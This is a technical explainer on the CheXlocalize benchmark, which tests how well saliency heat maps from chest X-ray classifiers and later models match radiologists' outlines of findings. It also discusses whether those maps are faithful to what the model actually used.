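# CheXlocalize: testing saliency maps against radiologists on chest X-rays

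## What is a saliency map, and how did CheXlocalize test it?

CheXlocalize is a public dataset of chest X-rays on which radiologists have outlined ten kinds of finding, including enlarged hearts, fluid around the lungs, and pacemakers. Researchers at Stanford, Harvard and several Vietnamese institutions built it to test saliency maps. A saliency map, or heat map, is an image that shows a method's estimate of how much each region of an input contributed to a neural network's output. On an X-ray it is usually a coloured overlay, with red where the contribution is large. The accompanying study, *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* by Saporta, Gui and colleagues, appeared in Nature Machine Intelligence in October 2022. The team scored seven heat-map methods against the outlines, then scored a second group of radiologists in the same way. The radiologists did better overall.

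People want heat maps because X-ray classifiers don't otherwise show which part of an image led to a prediction. Their training labels usually apply to a whole image, recording, for example, whether it shows pleural effusion (fluid between the lung and the chest wall). The labels don't mark where the fluid is, because outlining it is slow and expensive specialist work. The classifier's output is also limited to one probability per finding. *CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019) shows the X-ray of a patient with fluid on both sides of the chest, for which the network returned a probability of 0.936 for pleural effusion. The prediction is correct, but a doctor can't tell from the number whether it came from the fluid or from something that often accompanies fluid, such as a drainage tube. So Irvin and colleagues laid a heat map over the X-ray, and the bright areas fell on the effusions.

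That is the reassuring case. As Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* explains, a heat map could also reveal that a model relies on irrelevant spots. Commercial products already build on the idea: Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021), in an October preprint of the same study, noted that many of the large vendors of chest X-ray software display the location of a suspected abnormality. All of this assumes that the bright areas land in sensible places, which is something one can check, given enough radiologists. (A map can land in a sensible place and still misrepresent what the model used, but that is a different test.)

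### How Grad-CAM makes a heat map

The study's main results come from Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping), which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues designed for convolutional networks in *Grad-CAM* (2016). These networks slide small filters over an image, and each layer produces a stack of grids called feature maps. Each feature map records where one learned pattern occurs in the image. Early layers respond to edges and corners, while later layers respond to patterns closer to what a person would name. Grad-CAM normally uses the last convolutional layer because its patterns are the most meaningful and its grids still preserve position.

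Write *y^c* for the network's raw score for finding *c*, before its conversion to a probability, and *A^k_ij* for the value of feature map *k* at row *i* and column *j*. The gradient of *y^c* with respect to *A^k_ij* measures how much the score would rise if that one value rose slightly. Grad-CAM averages this gradient over all *Z* cells of the feature map:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

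This gives one weight per feature map. A large positive weight means that more of pattern *k* anywhere in the image would push the score for the finding up. Grad-CAM then multiplies every feature map by its weight, adds the results together cell by cell, and sets whatever is negative to zero (the function ReLU does exactly that):

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\right)$$

The method discards negative cells because they mark places where the evidence counts against the finding, and they probably belong to some other class in the picture. Selvaraju and colleagues found that without this step, the maps sometimes highlighted more than the class in question and located it less well.

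For some networks, the weights have a simpler meaning. DenseNet-121, the convolutional network behind the study's main results, averages each of its last feature maps to a single number and feeds those numbers into one linear layer. In that design, α is the linear layer's weight for the finding, up to a constant, and the map shows how much each position contributes to the score before negative values are removed.

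The final step is to enlarge *L^c*, which is as coarse as the feature maps. These were 14 by 14 cells in the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used most. DenseNet-121 halves the width and height of its input five times, so a 320-pixel X-ray becomes a 10 by 10 grid in which each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels. Bilinear interpolation stretches this grid to the size of the original X-ray, filling in each new pixel from its nearest neighbours on the grid. The result looks smooth, but the stretching adds no detail, and a catheter is far thinner than one cell.

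### The other six methods

Two of the other six are relatives of Grad-CAM. Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017), in *Grad-CAM++*, replaced the plain average of gradients with a weighted one that counts only positive gradients, so that several instances of the same object show up with similar strength. In their toy example, three feature maps on an 80-cell grid respond to patches of 15, 4 and 2 cells. Plain averaging gives them weights of 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, so the smallest patch nearly disappears from the map. Muhammad and Yeasin (2020), in *Eigen-CAM*, dropped gradients and projected the last layer's features onto their first principal component, the direction in which they vary most. Eigen-CAM doesn't use the class score, so a single network produces the same map for a given X-ray whether the finding of interest is fluid or a pacemaker, which makes the method a slightly odd choice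 for a test of explanations. *Grad-CAM for Visualizing Attention Regions of PCA and SVM Layers* (2025) likewise cautions that Eigen-CAM does not reflect a region's contribution to the class prediction.

Three more methods assign a value to each input pixel. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced integrated gradients, which starts from a neutral baseline such as a black image, moves in a straight line to the real image, and adds up each pixel's gradient along the way. DeepLIFT, as Chattopadhyay and colleagues describe it, replaces the instantaneous gradient with a ratio of finite changes. Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the output backwards through the network, layer by layer, until every pixel has a share of it. According to the survey *Explainable Deep Learning* (2020), integrated gradients always gives identical maps for two networks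 that compute the same function, but DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation may not.

Occlusion is the simplest of the seven methods and needs no access to the network's internals. It covers one patch of the image at a time, runs the classifier again, and records how far the score falls. This takes many runs per image, while Grad-CAM needs one forward pass and part of a backward one.

Saporta and colleagues ran Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and integrated gradients on three network designs (DenseNet-121, ResNet-152 and Inception-v4) and the remaining four methods on DenseNet-121 only. Grad-CAM with DenseNet-121 generally located findings best, so the team used that pair in the detailed comparison with radiologists. That comparison therefore reflects the best heat maps tested rather than typical ones.

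### The images and the radiologists

The X-rays come from CheXpert, a dataset of 224,316 chest X-rays from 65,240 patients at Stanford Hospital. Irvin and colleagues labelled the training images with a rule-based program that searches each radiology report for 14 observations and marks each one it finds as positive, negative or uncertain. A phrase such as "cannot exclude pneumothorax" counts as uncertain. Radiologists labelled the smaller validation and test sets by hand, with a majority vote of three radiologists for the validation set and five for the test set. CheXlocalize adds outlines to these two sets, which contain 234 validation images from 200 patients and 668 test images from 500 patients.

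Ten of the 14 labels made it into CheXlocalize. They are:

- atelectasis, which is collapsed lung tissue
- cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart
- consolidation, where fluid or other material fills the air spaces of the lung
- edema, fluid in the lung tissue
- enlarged cardiomediastinum, a widening of the central part of the chest
- lung lesion, such as a nodule or mass
- lung opacity, an abnormally white area of lung (also "airspace opacity" in the paper)
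- pleural effusion
- pneumothorax, air between the lung and the chest wall
- support devices, such as tubes, catheters and pacemakers

The team left out fracture and "pleural other" because the test set held fewer than ten examples of each. They also excluded pneumonia, because doctors diagnose it from more than the X-ray, and "no finding", because there is nothing to outline. Of the ten findings that remained, only 11 test X-rays show a pneumothorax and 50 a lung lesion, so scores for those two are less reliable than the rest. The findings also differ in how predictable their location is. An enlarged heart is in much the same place on every frontal X-ray, while a lesion can be anywhere in the lungs.

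Two board-certified radiologists, with 18 and 27 years of experience, outlined the findings on these images. Their outlines are the reference segmentations, against which the study scores everything else. Three other radiologists, certified in Vietnam and with 9, 10 and 18 years of experience, outlined the same findings on the test set under the same instructions. Their score against the reference is the radiologist benchmark. The study needs this benchmark because radiologists do not agree perfectly about where a hazy patch of lung begins and ends, so a heat map's score is hard to interpret without knowing how well a competent human does on the same task. The three also marked the single most representative point of each finding. For an enlarged heart, this was the centre of the heart; for a pneumothorax, it was the place where the pneumothorax is most evident.

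The radiologists followed instructions to outline every place where a finding occurred. In the support devices category, they outlined anything implanted or invasive and ignored ECG wires and stickers on the skin.

Saporta and colleagues asked both groups of radiologists to outline findings only where the CheXpert label was positive. The radiologists therefore knew which findings were present and only had to show where they were. The classifier was not given this information, which affects the scoring.

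The project changed considerably before publication. *Deep learning saliency maps do not accurately highlight diagnostically relevant regions* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, March 2021) tested Grad-CAM alone. The October 2021 preprint took the milder title that the paper still has, tested three methods, and called the dataset CheXplanation. A later version tested seven methods and renamed the dataset CheXlocalize. The number of released outlines fell from 885 on 234 validation images in the October preprint to 643 on the same number of images in the journal version. At that stage the team was releasing only the validation images, as a development set. The *CheXlocalize* page from AIMI, Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging, now lists the reference segmentations for both the validation and test sets, along with the benchmark radiologists' outlines and points for the test set, so anyone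 can score a new model on the same images and compare it with the same radiologists.

### From one X-ray to a mask and a point

The team shrank each test X-ray to 320 by 320 pixels and ran it through an ensemble, a group of networks whose outputs are averaged. The paper's results section describes 30 networks, but the Methods in the October preprint describe a more complicated procedure. The team trained each network design under four policies for the uncertain labels: ignore them, count them as negative, count them as positive, or treat them as a separate class. Each policy got three training runs, and each run produced ten saved snapshots, for a total of 120. For each finding, such as pleural effusion, the team kept the ten best-performing snapshots and averaged their heat maps to produce the final map. For all ten findings, these averaged maps overlapped more with the reference than maps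 from the single best snapshot did.

CheXlocalize then enlarges the map to the original image size and rescales its values to run from 0 to 1. The map still has no definite edge to compare with a radiologist's outline, so Otsu's method turns it into a mask. The method tries different cut-offs and keeps the one that best separates the pixels into a bright group and a dark group, by maximizing the variance between the groups. Pixels above the cut-off form the mask, and the rest are set to zero. The map's brightest pixel serves as its single point, the counterpart of the point that the benchmark radiologists chose.

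Any cut-off is arbitrary, and a bad one could make a good map score poorly. The team therefore also tried the cut-off that gave the best overlap on the validation images for each finding. The comparison with the radiologists showed no statistically significant difference between the two schemes.

The pipeline produces a heat map for every finding on every X-ray, whether or not the finding is present, and every map has a brightest pixel even when the model puts the probability near zero. An X-ray without pleural effusion has no reference segmentation of effusion to compare the map with. If the classifier missed an effusion, a poor score would count the classifier's mistake against the heat map, while the radiologists could not make that mistake because they knew in advance which findings were present. Saporta and colleagues therefore limited the main scores to cases with both a segmentation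 (from the map or from a benchmark radiologist) and a reference, which they call the true positive slice. A separate analysis covers the full dataset. The restriction is fair to the heat maps, but it leaves maps for findings that the model wrongly reported out of the main scores, and these are the maps that could mislead a doctor most.

### Two ways to keep score

The main measure is intersection over union, or IoU. It divides the area that two regions share by the area that they cover together:

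$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|M \cap R|}{|M \cup R|}$$

Here *M* is the mask from the heat map and *R* is the reference. An IoU of 0 means no overlap and 1 means a perfect match. Suppose the reference covers 100 pixels, the mask covers 300, and 80 pixels belong to both. Together they cover 100 + 300 − 80 = 320 pixels, so the IoU is 80/320 = 0.25. The mask covers four-fifths of the finding, but oversized masks score poorly on this measure. Even if it covered all 100 reference pixels, the IoU would be only 100/300, or 0.33. A finding's mIoU is the mean IoU over all its scored images.

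Hit rate is a much less demanding measure. A case is a hit if the single point falls inside the reference segmentation, and the hit rate is the share of cases that are hits. The size and shape of the mask don't matter. In the example above, the heat map would score a hit if its brightest pixel were among the 80 shared ones. The measure comes from the pointing game, and Selvaraju and colleagues had already objected that it captures only precision, because one good point earns full credit however much of the object the map misses. For example, if an X-ray shows fluid on both sides of the chest, a point in the fluid on either side counts as a hit.

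The two measures can disagree. In one of the paper's illustrations, a heat map for pleural effusion overlaps the reference with an IoU of only 0.078, but it counts as a hit because its brightest pixel lies inside the fluid. In another, a benchmark outline of an enlarged cardiomediastinum reaches an IoU of 0.682, but it counts as a miss because the representative point falls outside the reference. The heat map in the first illustration could help someone locate the effusion but not measure its extent. The team resampled the test set 1,000 times to obtain 95% confidence intervals for both measures.

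The study uses a separate measure, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), for the classifier's accuracy. AUROC is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen X-ray with the finding higher than a randomly chosen one without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. Irvin and colleagues reached 0.97 for pleural effusion and 0.85 for atelectasis on the CheXpert test set. A network can have a high AUROC even if none of its heat maps touch the finding, because the ranking depends only on the probabilities.

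## How far did the heat maps fall short, and have later models done better?

Grad-CAM on DenseNet-121 located findings less well than the benchmark radiologists did. Averaged over the ten findings, its mIoU was 24.0% lower than theirs (95% confidence interval 18.2% to 29.6%) and its hit rate was 29.4% lower (23.1% to 35.5%). These percentages are relative to the radiologists' scores. The mean hit rate was about 0.575 for the heat maps and 0.814 for the radiologists.

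The result depended heavily on the finding and somewhat on the measure. By mIoU, the heat maps were significantly worse than the radiologists on five findings and significantly better on two, atelectasis and consolidation. By hit rate, they were significantly worse on seven and significantly better on none. These are the hit rates for eight of the ten findings:

| Finding | Grad-CAM | Radiologists |
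|---|---|---|
| Cardiomegaly | 0.903 | 0.972 |
| Enlarged cardiomediastinum | 0.818 | 0.957 |
| Consolidation | 0.738 | 0.510 |
| Pleural effusion | 0.507 | 0.718 |
| Atelectasis | 0.501 | 0.870 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.392 | 1.000 |
| Support devices | 0.355 | 0.933 |
| Lung lesion | 0.290 | 0.850 |

Support devices are the most awkward case for anyone who hopes that an accurate classifier will also have accurate heat maps. The classifier's AUROC for them was 0.969, among its highest for any finding, yet the maps reached an mIoU of only 0.163 and missed the device about two times in three. For cardiomegaly, the mIoU was 0.452 and the hit rate 0.903. An enlarged heart is big, compact and predictably placed, so a map can score well there without being very precise. (A position control, which keeps a box's size and changes only its place, can estimate how much of a score comes from typical anatomy.)

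Consolidation is one of the two findings on which the heat maps beat the radiologists. The maps' mIoU of 0.408 was 128.1% above the radiologists' score, which must therefore have been about 0.18 (0.408 / 2.281). The maps did slightly worse on consolidation than on cardiomegaly, but they beat the benchmark radiologists because those radiologists and the reference radiologists disagreed so much about where the consolidation was. Even on the finding where the two groups agreed best, the benchmark radiologists reached an mIoU of only 0.720.

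The result for atelectasis is stranger, because the heat maps beat the radiologists on mIoU but had a much lower hit rate, 0.501 against 0.870. The radiologists usually knew where the collapsed lung was, but their outlines differed from the reference. A doctor who mainly wants to know where to look would do better with the radiologist's point than with the map's.

Lung lesions showed the largest gap on both measures. The maps' mIoU was 76.2% below the radiologists', and their hit rate was 65.9% below, with an interval of 35.3% to 91.7%. That interval is wide because the test set has few lung lesions. *Beyond Diagnosis* (Gosai, Kavishwar and colleagues, 2025) counts 14 test X-rays with a lung lesion, 10 with a pneumothorax and 35 with consolidation. The 2022 paper's figures of 50 for lung lesion and 11 for pneumothorax come from an analysis that also included false positives, so the lower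 counts probably apply to the hit rates.

### The other heat-map methods were close behind

Grad-CAM's lead over the other methods was small. On DenseNet-121, its average hit rate was 0.575, compared with about 0.55 for Grad-CAM++ and integrated gradients and about 0.54 for DeepLIFT. The gap between Grad-CAM and the radiologists was roughly ten times its lead over the runners-up, so choosing another of these methods would not have changed the main conclusion.

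A different saliency method might have done better on pneumothorax. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT both reached a hit rate of 0.801, about twice Grad-CAM's 0.392. A pneumothorax often appears as a thin rim of air, which a method that scores individual pixels ought to locate better than one that scores large cells. But these rates come from only about ten X-rays, so the difference is about eight hits instead of four.

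### Small, thin and irregular findings

Saporta and colleagues first reviewed the heat maps with a radiologist to find out what went wrong. The masks tended to be much larger than the radiologists' outlines and often crossed clear anatomical boundaries. Where an X-ray showed several instances of a finding, the map frequently merged them into one large area. For findings with complicated shapes, it also covered a good deal of healthy tissue.

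Saporta and colleagues then measured four features of each reference segmentation: size as a share of the image, number of instances, or separate parts (fluid on both sides of the chest makes two), elongation, and irrectangularity. The last two are based on the smallest rectangle that encloses the finding. Elongation measures how long and narrow the finding is, and irrectangularity measures how poorly it fills the rectangle. The team rescaled every feature to run from 0 to 1 and fitted a separate linear regression for each, with the heat map's IoU as the outcome. Each coefficient is therefore the expected change in IoU between the lowest and highest values of that feature in the data.

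The maps did best on findings that were large, compact and roughly rectangular. The regression coefficients were 0.566 (0.526 to 0.606) for size, −0.425 (−0.497 to −0.354) for elongation and −0.256 (−0.292 to −0.219) for irrectangularity. The coefficient for the number of instances, −0.115, was not significant after the team corrected for multiple tests. Regressions with hits and misses as the outcome gave the same pattern. Overlap also rose with the classifier's confidence in its prediction.

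Part of the size effect is arithmetic, because the same error at the edges lowers IoU far more for a small finding than for a large one. Suppose a mask extends 32 pixels, or one cell of the Grad-CAM grid, past every side of a square finding. If the finding is 160 pixels wide, the mask is 224 pixels wide and the IoU is 160²/224², or 0.51. If the finding is 32 pixels wide, the mask is 96 pixels wide and the IoU is 32²/96², or 0.11. This would be true of a radiologist's outline too, so the team also ran regressions on the difference between the heat map's score and the radiologists'. Size, elongation and irrectangularity still predicted the gap in IoU, and all four features predicted the gap in hits. So small and complicated findings were harder for the heat maps than for people. The regressions don't show whether size or shape matters more, because each one used a single feature and many findings,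 such as catheters, are both small and elongated.

Saporta and colleagues suspect that the maps fell short because they are too coarse. They give the Grad-CAM grid as 14 by 14 cells, but it was actually 10 by 10, which makes their explanation more plausible. Coarseness is probably not the whole problem, though, because integrated gradients and DeepLIFT work at the level of pixels and still did slightly worse than Grad-CAM on average.

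### A network that scores each patch separately

Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues (2025), in *MedicalPatchNet*, changed the classifier instead of the heat-map method. Their network cuts a 512-pixel X-ray into an 8 by 8 grid of patches and runs the same convolutional network, EfficientNetV2-S, on each patch without any information from the others. Patch *i* receives a raw score *z_i* for a finding, and the score for the whole X-ray is the average:

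$$Z = \frac{1}{64}\sum_{i=1}^{64} z_i$$

A sigmoid function then turns *Z* into a probability. The heat map is the grid of patch scores, so it shows exactly how much each patch added to the result or took away from it. A smoother version shifts the image several times and averages the resulting grids. However, the network can't combine evidence from distant parts of the image, such as an enlarged heart and fluid in both lungs. In practice this made little difference to performance. The mean AUROC on the ten findings was 0.907, against 0.908 for an ordinary EfficientNetV2-S that processes the whole image at once.

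MedicalPatchNet's maps had a mean hit rate of 0.485 on CheXlocalize, compared with 0.376 for Grad-CAM on the ordinary network. The improvement was largest on pneumothorax, which had only a handful of X-rays, and on support devices, where the hit rate rose from 0.272 to 0.668. The new rate for devices is nearly double the 0.355 that Grad-CAM reached in 2022.

However, MedicalPatchNet's average hit rate of 0.485 is lower than the 2022 pipeline's 0.575 on the same images. The Grad-CAM baseline in Wienholt and colleagues is surprisingly weak, with a hit rate of 0.376 for cardiomegaly, compared with 0.903 for the 2022 pipeline. They used a different network and do not describe averaging over many trained copies, which had helped in 2022. These differences may explain some of the gap. MedicalPatchNet clearly beat Grad-CAM under one team's training choices, but whether it would beat a well-tuned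 ensemble is unknown.

The mIoU results depend on which cases are counted. On true positives, which the 2022 study used for its main scores, Grad-CAM++ came first with 0.238, and the better of the two MedicalPatchNet maps had 0.168. Wienholt and colleagues prefer an average that also includes false positives and false negatives, each of which has an IoU of zero. MedicalPatchNet led on that average with 0.069, and the best of the other methods had 0.054. The version that led multiplies each patch score by the predicted probability, so the map for an unlikely finding fades and may produce no mask. Fading the map in this way is useful in a clinic, but it is not the same as outlining a finding accurately.

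### Models that learn from radiology reports

Much of the recent work uses vision-language models, which learn from X-rays paired with radiologists' written reports. A user can type the name of a finding, and the model returns a score and a map of how well each part of the image matches the text. *AlphaRAD* (You, Gao and McIntosh, 2026) scored its own model and seven others on CheXlocalize. The best version of AlphaRAD reached a mean hit rate of 0.669 over the ten findings, compared with 0.654 for RadZero, the next best model, and 0.071 for the weakest.

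Almost all of the improvement from 0.575 in 2022 to AlphaRAD's 0.669 comes from two findings, lung lesion (0.290 to 0.714) and pneumothorax (0.392 to 0.800), which together account for about 24 X-rays. On the other eight findings, AlphaRAD averages 0.647 and the 2022 pipeline 0.633. Even that small gap could come from scoring, because You et al. also describe a more generous rule that requires the peak to fall inside a bounding box. A box always covers at least as much area as the finding's outline, and far more for a diagonal catheter. There may therefore have been no progress on most findings. Sharper input images did not help either, since the 518-pixel version of AlphaRAD scored 0.634, below the 0.669 of the 224-pixel version.

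In *RadPRISM*, Drexel, Fritzsche and colleagues (2026) kept the original rule, so their scores are easier to compare with those from 2022. They developed their model on 323,562 X-rays from a Munich hospital. They used a language model to split each report into 19 clinical concepts, and gave the X-ray model no information about where findings were. The X-ray model's hit rate for cardiomegaly was 0.983, about the same as the radiologists' 0.972. Its hit rates for atelectasis (0.746) and lung lesion (0.643) were well above those of the 2022 heat maps but below the radiologists'.

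On pneumothorax, RadPRISM ranked the X-rays almost perfectly (AUROC 0.973) but put its peak in the right place on only one in ten (hit rate 0.100). Drexel and colleagues think that the thin line at the edge of a collapsed lung is close to the limit of what the model can resolve, and that the model probably recognizes the condition from its surroundings, such as a chest tube inserted to treat it. RadPRISM also did poorly at locating enlarged cardiomediastinum (hit rate 0.657, against the radiologists' 0.957), because its training scheme treated the heart and the rest of the central chest as separate concepts, while the CheXlocalize outline includes both.

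Comparisons within a single paper also deserve much more trust than comparisons across papers. Both teams tested CARZero, an earlier vision-language model, on CheXlocalize. Its hit rate for atelectasis was 0.559 according to You and colleagues and 0.172 according to Drexel and colleagues. For pleural effusion, the figures were 0.408 and 0.214. The box rule might explain part of this, and differences in how the teams prompted the model or extracted its maps might explain the rest. These gaps are larger than most of the improvements reported for new models.

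### Asking a chatbot to point

Gosai and colleagues tested general-purpose models that produce no heat map. They cropped each X-ray, shrank it to 256 by 256 pixels, and drew an 8 by 8 grid over it, labeling each cell with a letter and a number. The prompt stated that a particular finding was present, an advantage the benchmark radiologists also had, and asked for the one cell where the finding was most prominent.

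Because the answer was a cell rather than a point, a hit was redefined as a cell at least half covered by the reference segmentation. In 4.4% of the images, no cell was covered that much, usually because the finding was very small, so any overlap counted as a hit. The new rule is stricter than the original for thin findings that cross many cells without filling half of any of them, so the comparison with the 2022 scores is approximate.

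GPT-5 had a mean hit rate of 0.497 across nine findings (the team left out support devices), compared with 0.391 for GPT-4 and 0.177 for MedGemma, an open Google model trained on medical data. The 2022 Grad-CAM pipeline averaged 0.599 on the same findings, and the radiologists averaged 0.801. Choosing cells at random would have scored 0.119.

GPT-4 did well on findings whose location is predictable from anatomy. It scored 0.923 on enlarged cardiomediastinum, better than the Grad-CAM pipeline's 0.818, and 0.891 on cardiomegaly, where it consistently chose cells in the middle of the image. It often chose a central cell for edema too, although edema is in the lungs. On atelectasis, which can occur in many places, it scored 0.113, barely above the chance level of 0.095. GPT-5 scored 0.486 on atelectasis, and its answers followed the true distribution of findings much more closely. It did worse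 than GPT-4 on cardiomegaly (0.720), perhaps because it varied its answers more.

A radiologist who reviewed the misses on frontal X-rays judged 6.3% of GPT-5's answers anatomically implausible, compared with 18.0% for GPT-4 and 29.9% for MedGemma. On one X-ray, both GPT models placed a pneumothorax in the shoulder. Showing the models three solved examples raised GPT-5's score to 0.521 and MedGemma's to 0.320, while asking them to reason step by step lowered GPT-5's to 0.474. Without examples, MedGemma's medical training made no difference; the general model Google built it from scored 0.176. MedGemma may have struggled partly with the grid task itself, since with randomness switched off it chose one of the same two central cells in 96.7% of its answers.

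GPT-5 was released in August 2025, so its score is weak evidence of what the best models can do now. Nobody appears to have published a CheXlocalize score for a general-purpose model released in 2026. The closest available comparison is *CheXthought* (2026), a blinded study of written explanations of chest X-rays by people and by newer models. For spatial localization, the human explanations had an average rating of 4.88. MedGemma 1.5 averaged 4.34, ahead of GPT 5.2 (3.79) and Claude Opus 4.5 (3.50). MedGemma's lead reverses the order that Gosai and colleagues found, but these ratings are for written descriptions, and a model can name the right part of the lung without being able to mark it on the image. GPT 5.2's localization rating was also lower on abnormal X-rays (3.42) than on normal ones (4.20).

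## Does a poor match with radiologists mean the explanation is wrong?

A poor match with radiologists doesn't necessarily mean the explanation is wrong, because a heat map can be judged by two standards. Plausibility is how well it matches what a human expert would point to, and faithfulness is how well it matches what the model used. The CheXlocalize scores measure only plausibility. Suppose a classifier predicts pneumothorax by detecting the chest tube used to treat the condition, and the heat map marks the tube. The map would score close to zero because the radiologists outlined the pneumothorax itself, but it would still be faithful. It would also be useful, because a classifier that relies on the tube will probably miss an untreated pneumothorax.

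### Is the model at fault, or the method?

A poor match with radiologists doesn't show whether the model or the saliency method is at fault, a problem the CheXlocalize team raised about its own study. If the model relies on a confounder, such as the tube, and the method is accurate, the map misses the finding and correctly shows the model's error. If the model relies on the finding but the method is inaccurate, the map also misses, and a hospital might reject a sound model. The team calls this its "nightmare scenario". The map can also miss the finding when both the model and the method are faulty, and the score is equally poor in all three cases.

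A poor score doesn't strictly prove that either the model or the saliency method is at fault. The Grad-CAM grid is so coarse that a map could mark the right cells for a catheter and still have a very low IoU.

A good match with radiologists doesn't prove the explanation right either. If a drainage tube runs through a pleural effusion, a classifier that reacts only to the tube can produce a map that peaks inside the fluid. A saliency method that ignored the model and always highlighted the middle of the chest would score well on enlarged hearts. Separating the model's effect on the score from the method's requires either analyzing the method mathematically or running an experiment that changes the model or the image.

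### What the class activation map adds up to

For networks like DenseNet-121, the mathematics settles part of the question. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, set out the argument. Write *A_k* for the last feature maps, each a grid of *H* × *W* cells, and *w_kc* and *b_c* for the final linear layer's weights and bias. The raw score for finding *c* is then:

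$$z_c = b_c + \sum_k w_{kc}\,\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{u,v} A_k(u,v)$$

The class activation map, an older relative of Grad-CAM, applies the same weights to each cell without averaging first:

$$M_c(u,v) = \sum_k w_{kc}\,A_k(u,v)$$

Summing the map over all its cells and comparing the result with the first equation gives

$$\sum_{u,v} M_c(u,v) = HW\,(z_c - b_c)$$

The map therefore divides the evidence in the last layer exactly among its cells. On a 10 by 10 grid with a score of 1 and a bias of −2, the cells add up to 300, so a cell with the value 30 supplied a tenth of the total. Grad-CAM is the same map divided by *HW*, with negative cells set to zero. Chapagai and colleagues confirmed this on eight X-rays. Before negative cells were set to zero, the two calculations differed by at most 0.0000153, on maps with a peak value of 31.25.

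The displayed map loses some of this exactness. If the positive cells add up to 500 and the negative cells to −200, Grad-CAM displays only the positive cells. CheXlocalize then rescales the map, so the total of 500 is lost too.

The larger problem is that a cell in the last layer is not the same thing as a patch of the X-ray. The last block of DenseNet-121 has 16 layers, each with a filter that combines a cell with its immediate neighbours. Information can therefore travel one cell per layer, and 16 steps are enough to cross a grid 10 cells wide. A cell over the base of the lung can contain evidence from a tube near the collarbone. Nearby pixels probably count for more than distant ones, but the identity doesn't guarantee it. (MedicalPatchNet avoids this problem by scoring each patch separately.)

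Qiu (2026), in *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*, tested how well the maps agree with the effect of changing the image directly. Qiu covered each cell of a 16 by 16 grid in turn with the image's average brightness, recorded the change in the classifier's score, and compared the resulting ranking of the cells with their ranking in the heat map. On CheXlocalize, the average rank correlation was 0.238 for class activation maps and 0.197 for Grad-CAM, where 1 would be perfect agreement. So a map that accounts exactly for the last layer is only weakly related to how the score changes when part of the image is covered. Some of the disagreement may come from the test itself, since a grey square is unlike anything in the network's training data.

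### Do the maps depend on what the model learned?

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed that a faithful method's heat maps should, at a minimum, change when one destroys what the network has learned. They replaced the network's weights with random values, starting at the output and working backwards, and compared the maps before and after. In a second test, they trained a network on shuffled labels. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, a gradient method that discards negative values on the way back through the network, produced nearly the same maps even after the weights were randomized. Those maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no model at all. Integrated gradients fell in between, because the signs of its pixel values became scrambled almost immediately but the bird in the test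 photograph was still recognizable.

*Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020) applied the weight test to eight methods, using one chest X-ray dataset with outlines of pneumothorax and another with boxes around pneumonia. A method passed if its maps from the original and randomized networks differed at least as much as its maps of two different X-rays typically did. Five methods failed on pneumothorax and two on pneumonia, while Grad-CAM passed on both. XRAI, which builds on integrated gradients by adding up whole regions, agreed best with the radiologists on both datasets, but its maps were among the least sensitive to the model and failed the weight test on both.

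These tests are less decisive than they first appeared. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the results depend on the task. Guided backpropagation passed when images contained several objects and only one determined the label, as it had on both of Arun and colleagues' datasets. *Gradient-Based Saliency Maps Are Not Trustworthy Visual Explanations* (Venkatesh, Mutasa and colleagues, 2024) tested methods on bone and joint images. XRAI and integrated gradients passed its sensitivity test, but no method met all four of its criteria for trustworthiness.

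Passing the randomization test also means little for Grad-CAM on a network like DenseNet-121. Grad-CAM computes its map partly from the final layer's weights, so randomizing them is almost certain to change the map. Chapagai and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.030 between the maps before and after they did this. They also compared Grad-CAM on the same network with LIME, which explains a classifier by fitting a simple linear model to its outputs on altered copies of an image, and SHAP, which divides the classifier's score among the pixels by comparison with background images. They measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest. Grad-CAM and SHAP agreed fairly well on this measure, with correlations of 0.657 to 0.792, but LIME's correlations with the other two were between 0.063 and 0.454, so the three methods can't all explain the network completely.

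In *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2024) applied a further test, that a map should change when the prediction changes and stay the same when it doesn't. They made subtle alterations to chest X-rays from CheXpert and measured how closely changes in the map tracked changes in the prediction. The best of seven saliency methods reached a coefficient of only 0.25 for sensitivity (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.38) and 0.12 for robustness (0.0 to 0.25). In a commercial prototype, the alterations lowered the AUROC by 8.6% without affecting the heat map. Radiologists trying to identify the altered X-rays were right less than 44.8% of the time.

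For class activation maps, the identity explains how both failures can happen. Halving the value of every cell lowers the score but leaves the rescaled picture unchanged. Redistributing the values among cells while keeping their total the same changes the picture but not the score. Zhang and colleagues made the alterations for the test, so their results show that such mismatches are possible, but not how often they occur in ordinary practice.

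### Training a model to use the right region

If a misplaced map reliably indicated a bad model, models with corrected maps should be better. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) initially believed this, as they describe in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*. They used expert-drawn masks during training to discourage networks from relying on anything outside the marked region. Some methods penalized gradients outside the mask, and others trained the network to represent an image the same way whether or not its background was scrambled.

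The first experiment used an artificial task, in which the network had to tell whether an image contained one cross or two. In the training images, a small box in one of the bottom corners indicated the answer. In the validation images, the box was in the opposite corner, so an ordinary network that had learned the shortcut got everything wrong (AUROC 0). The mask-based methods moved the heat maps away from the box and improved performance, as expected. But a control network, trained on images with scrambled backgrounds, also learned to count crosses. Its heat maps still highlighted the box, so anyone who judged it by them would have rejected a model that worked.

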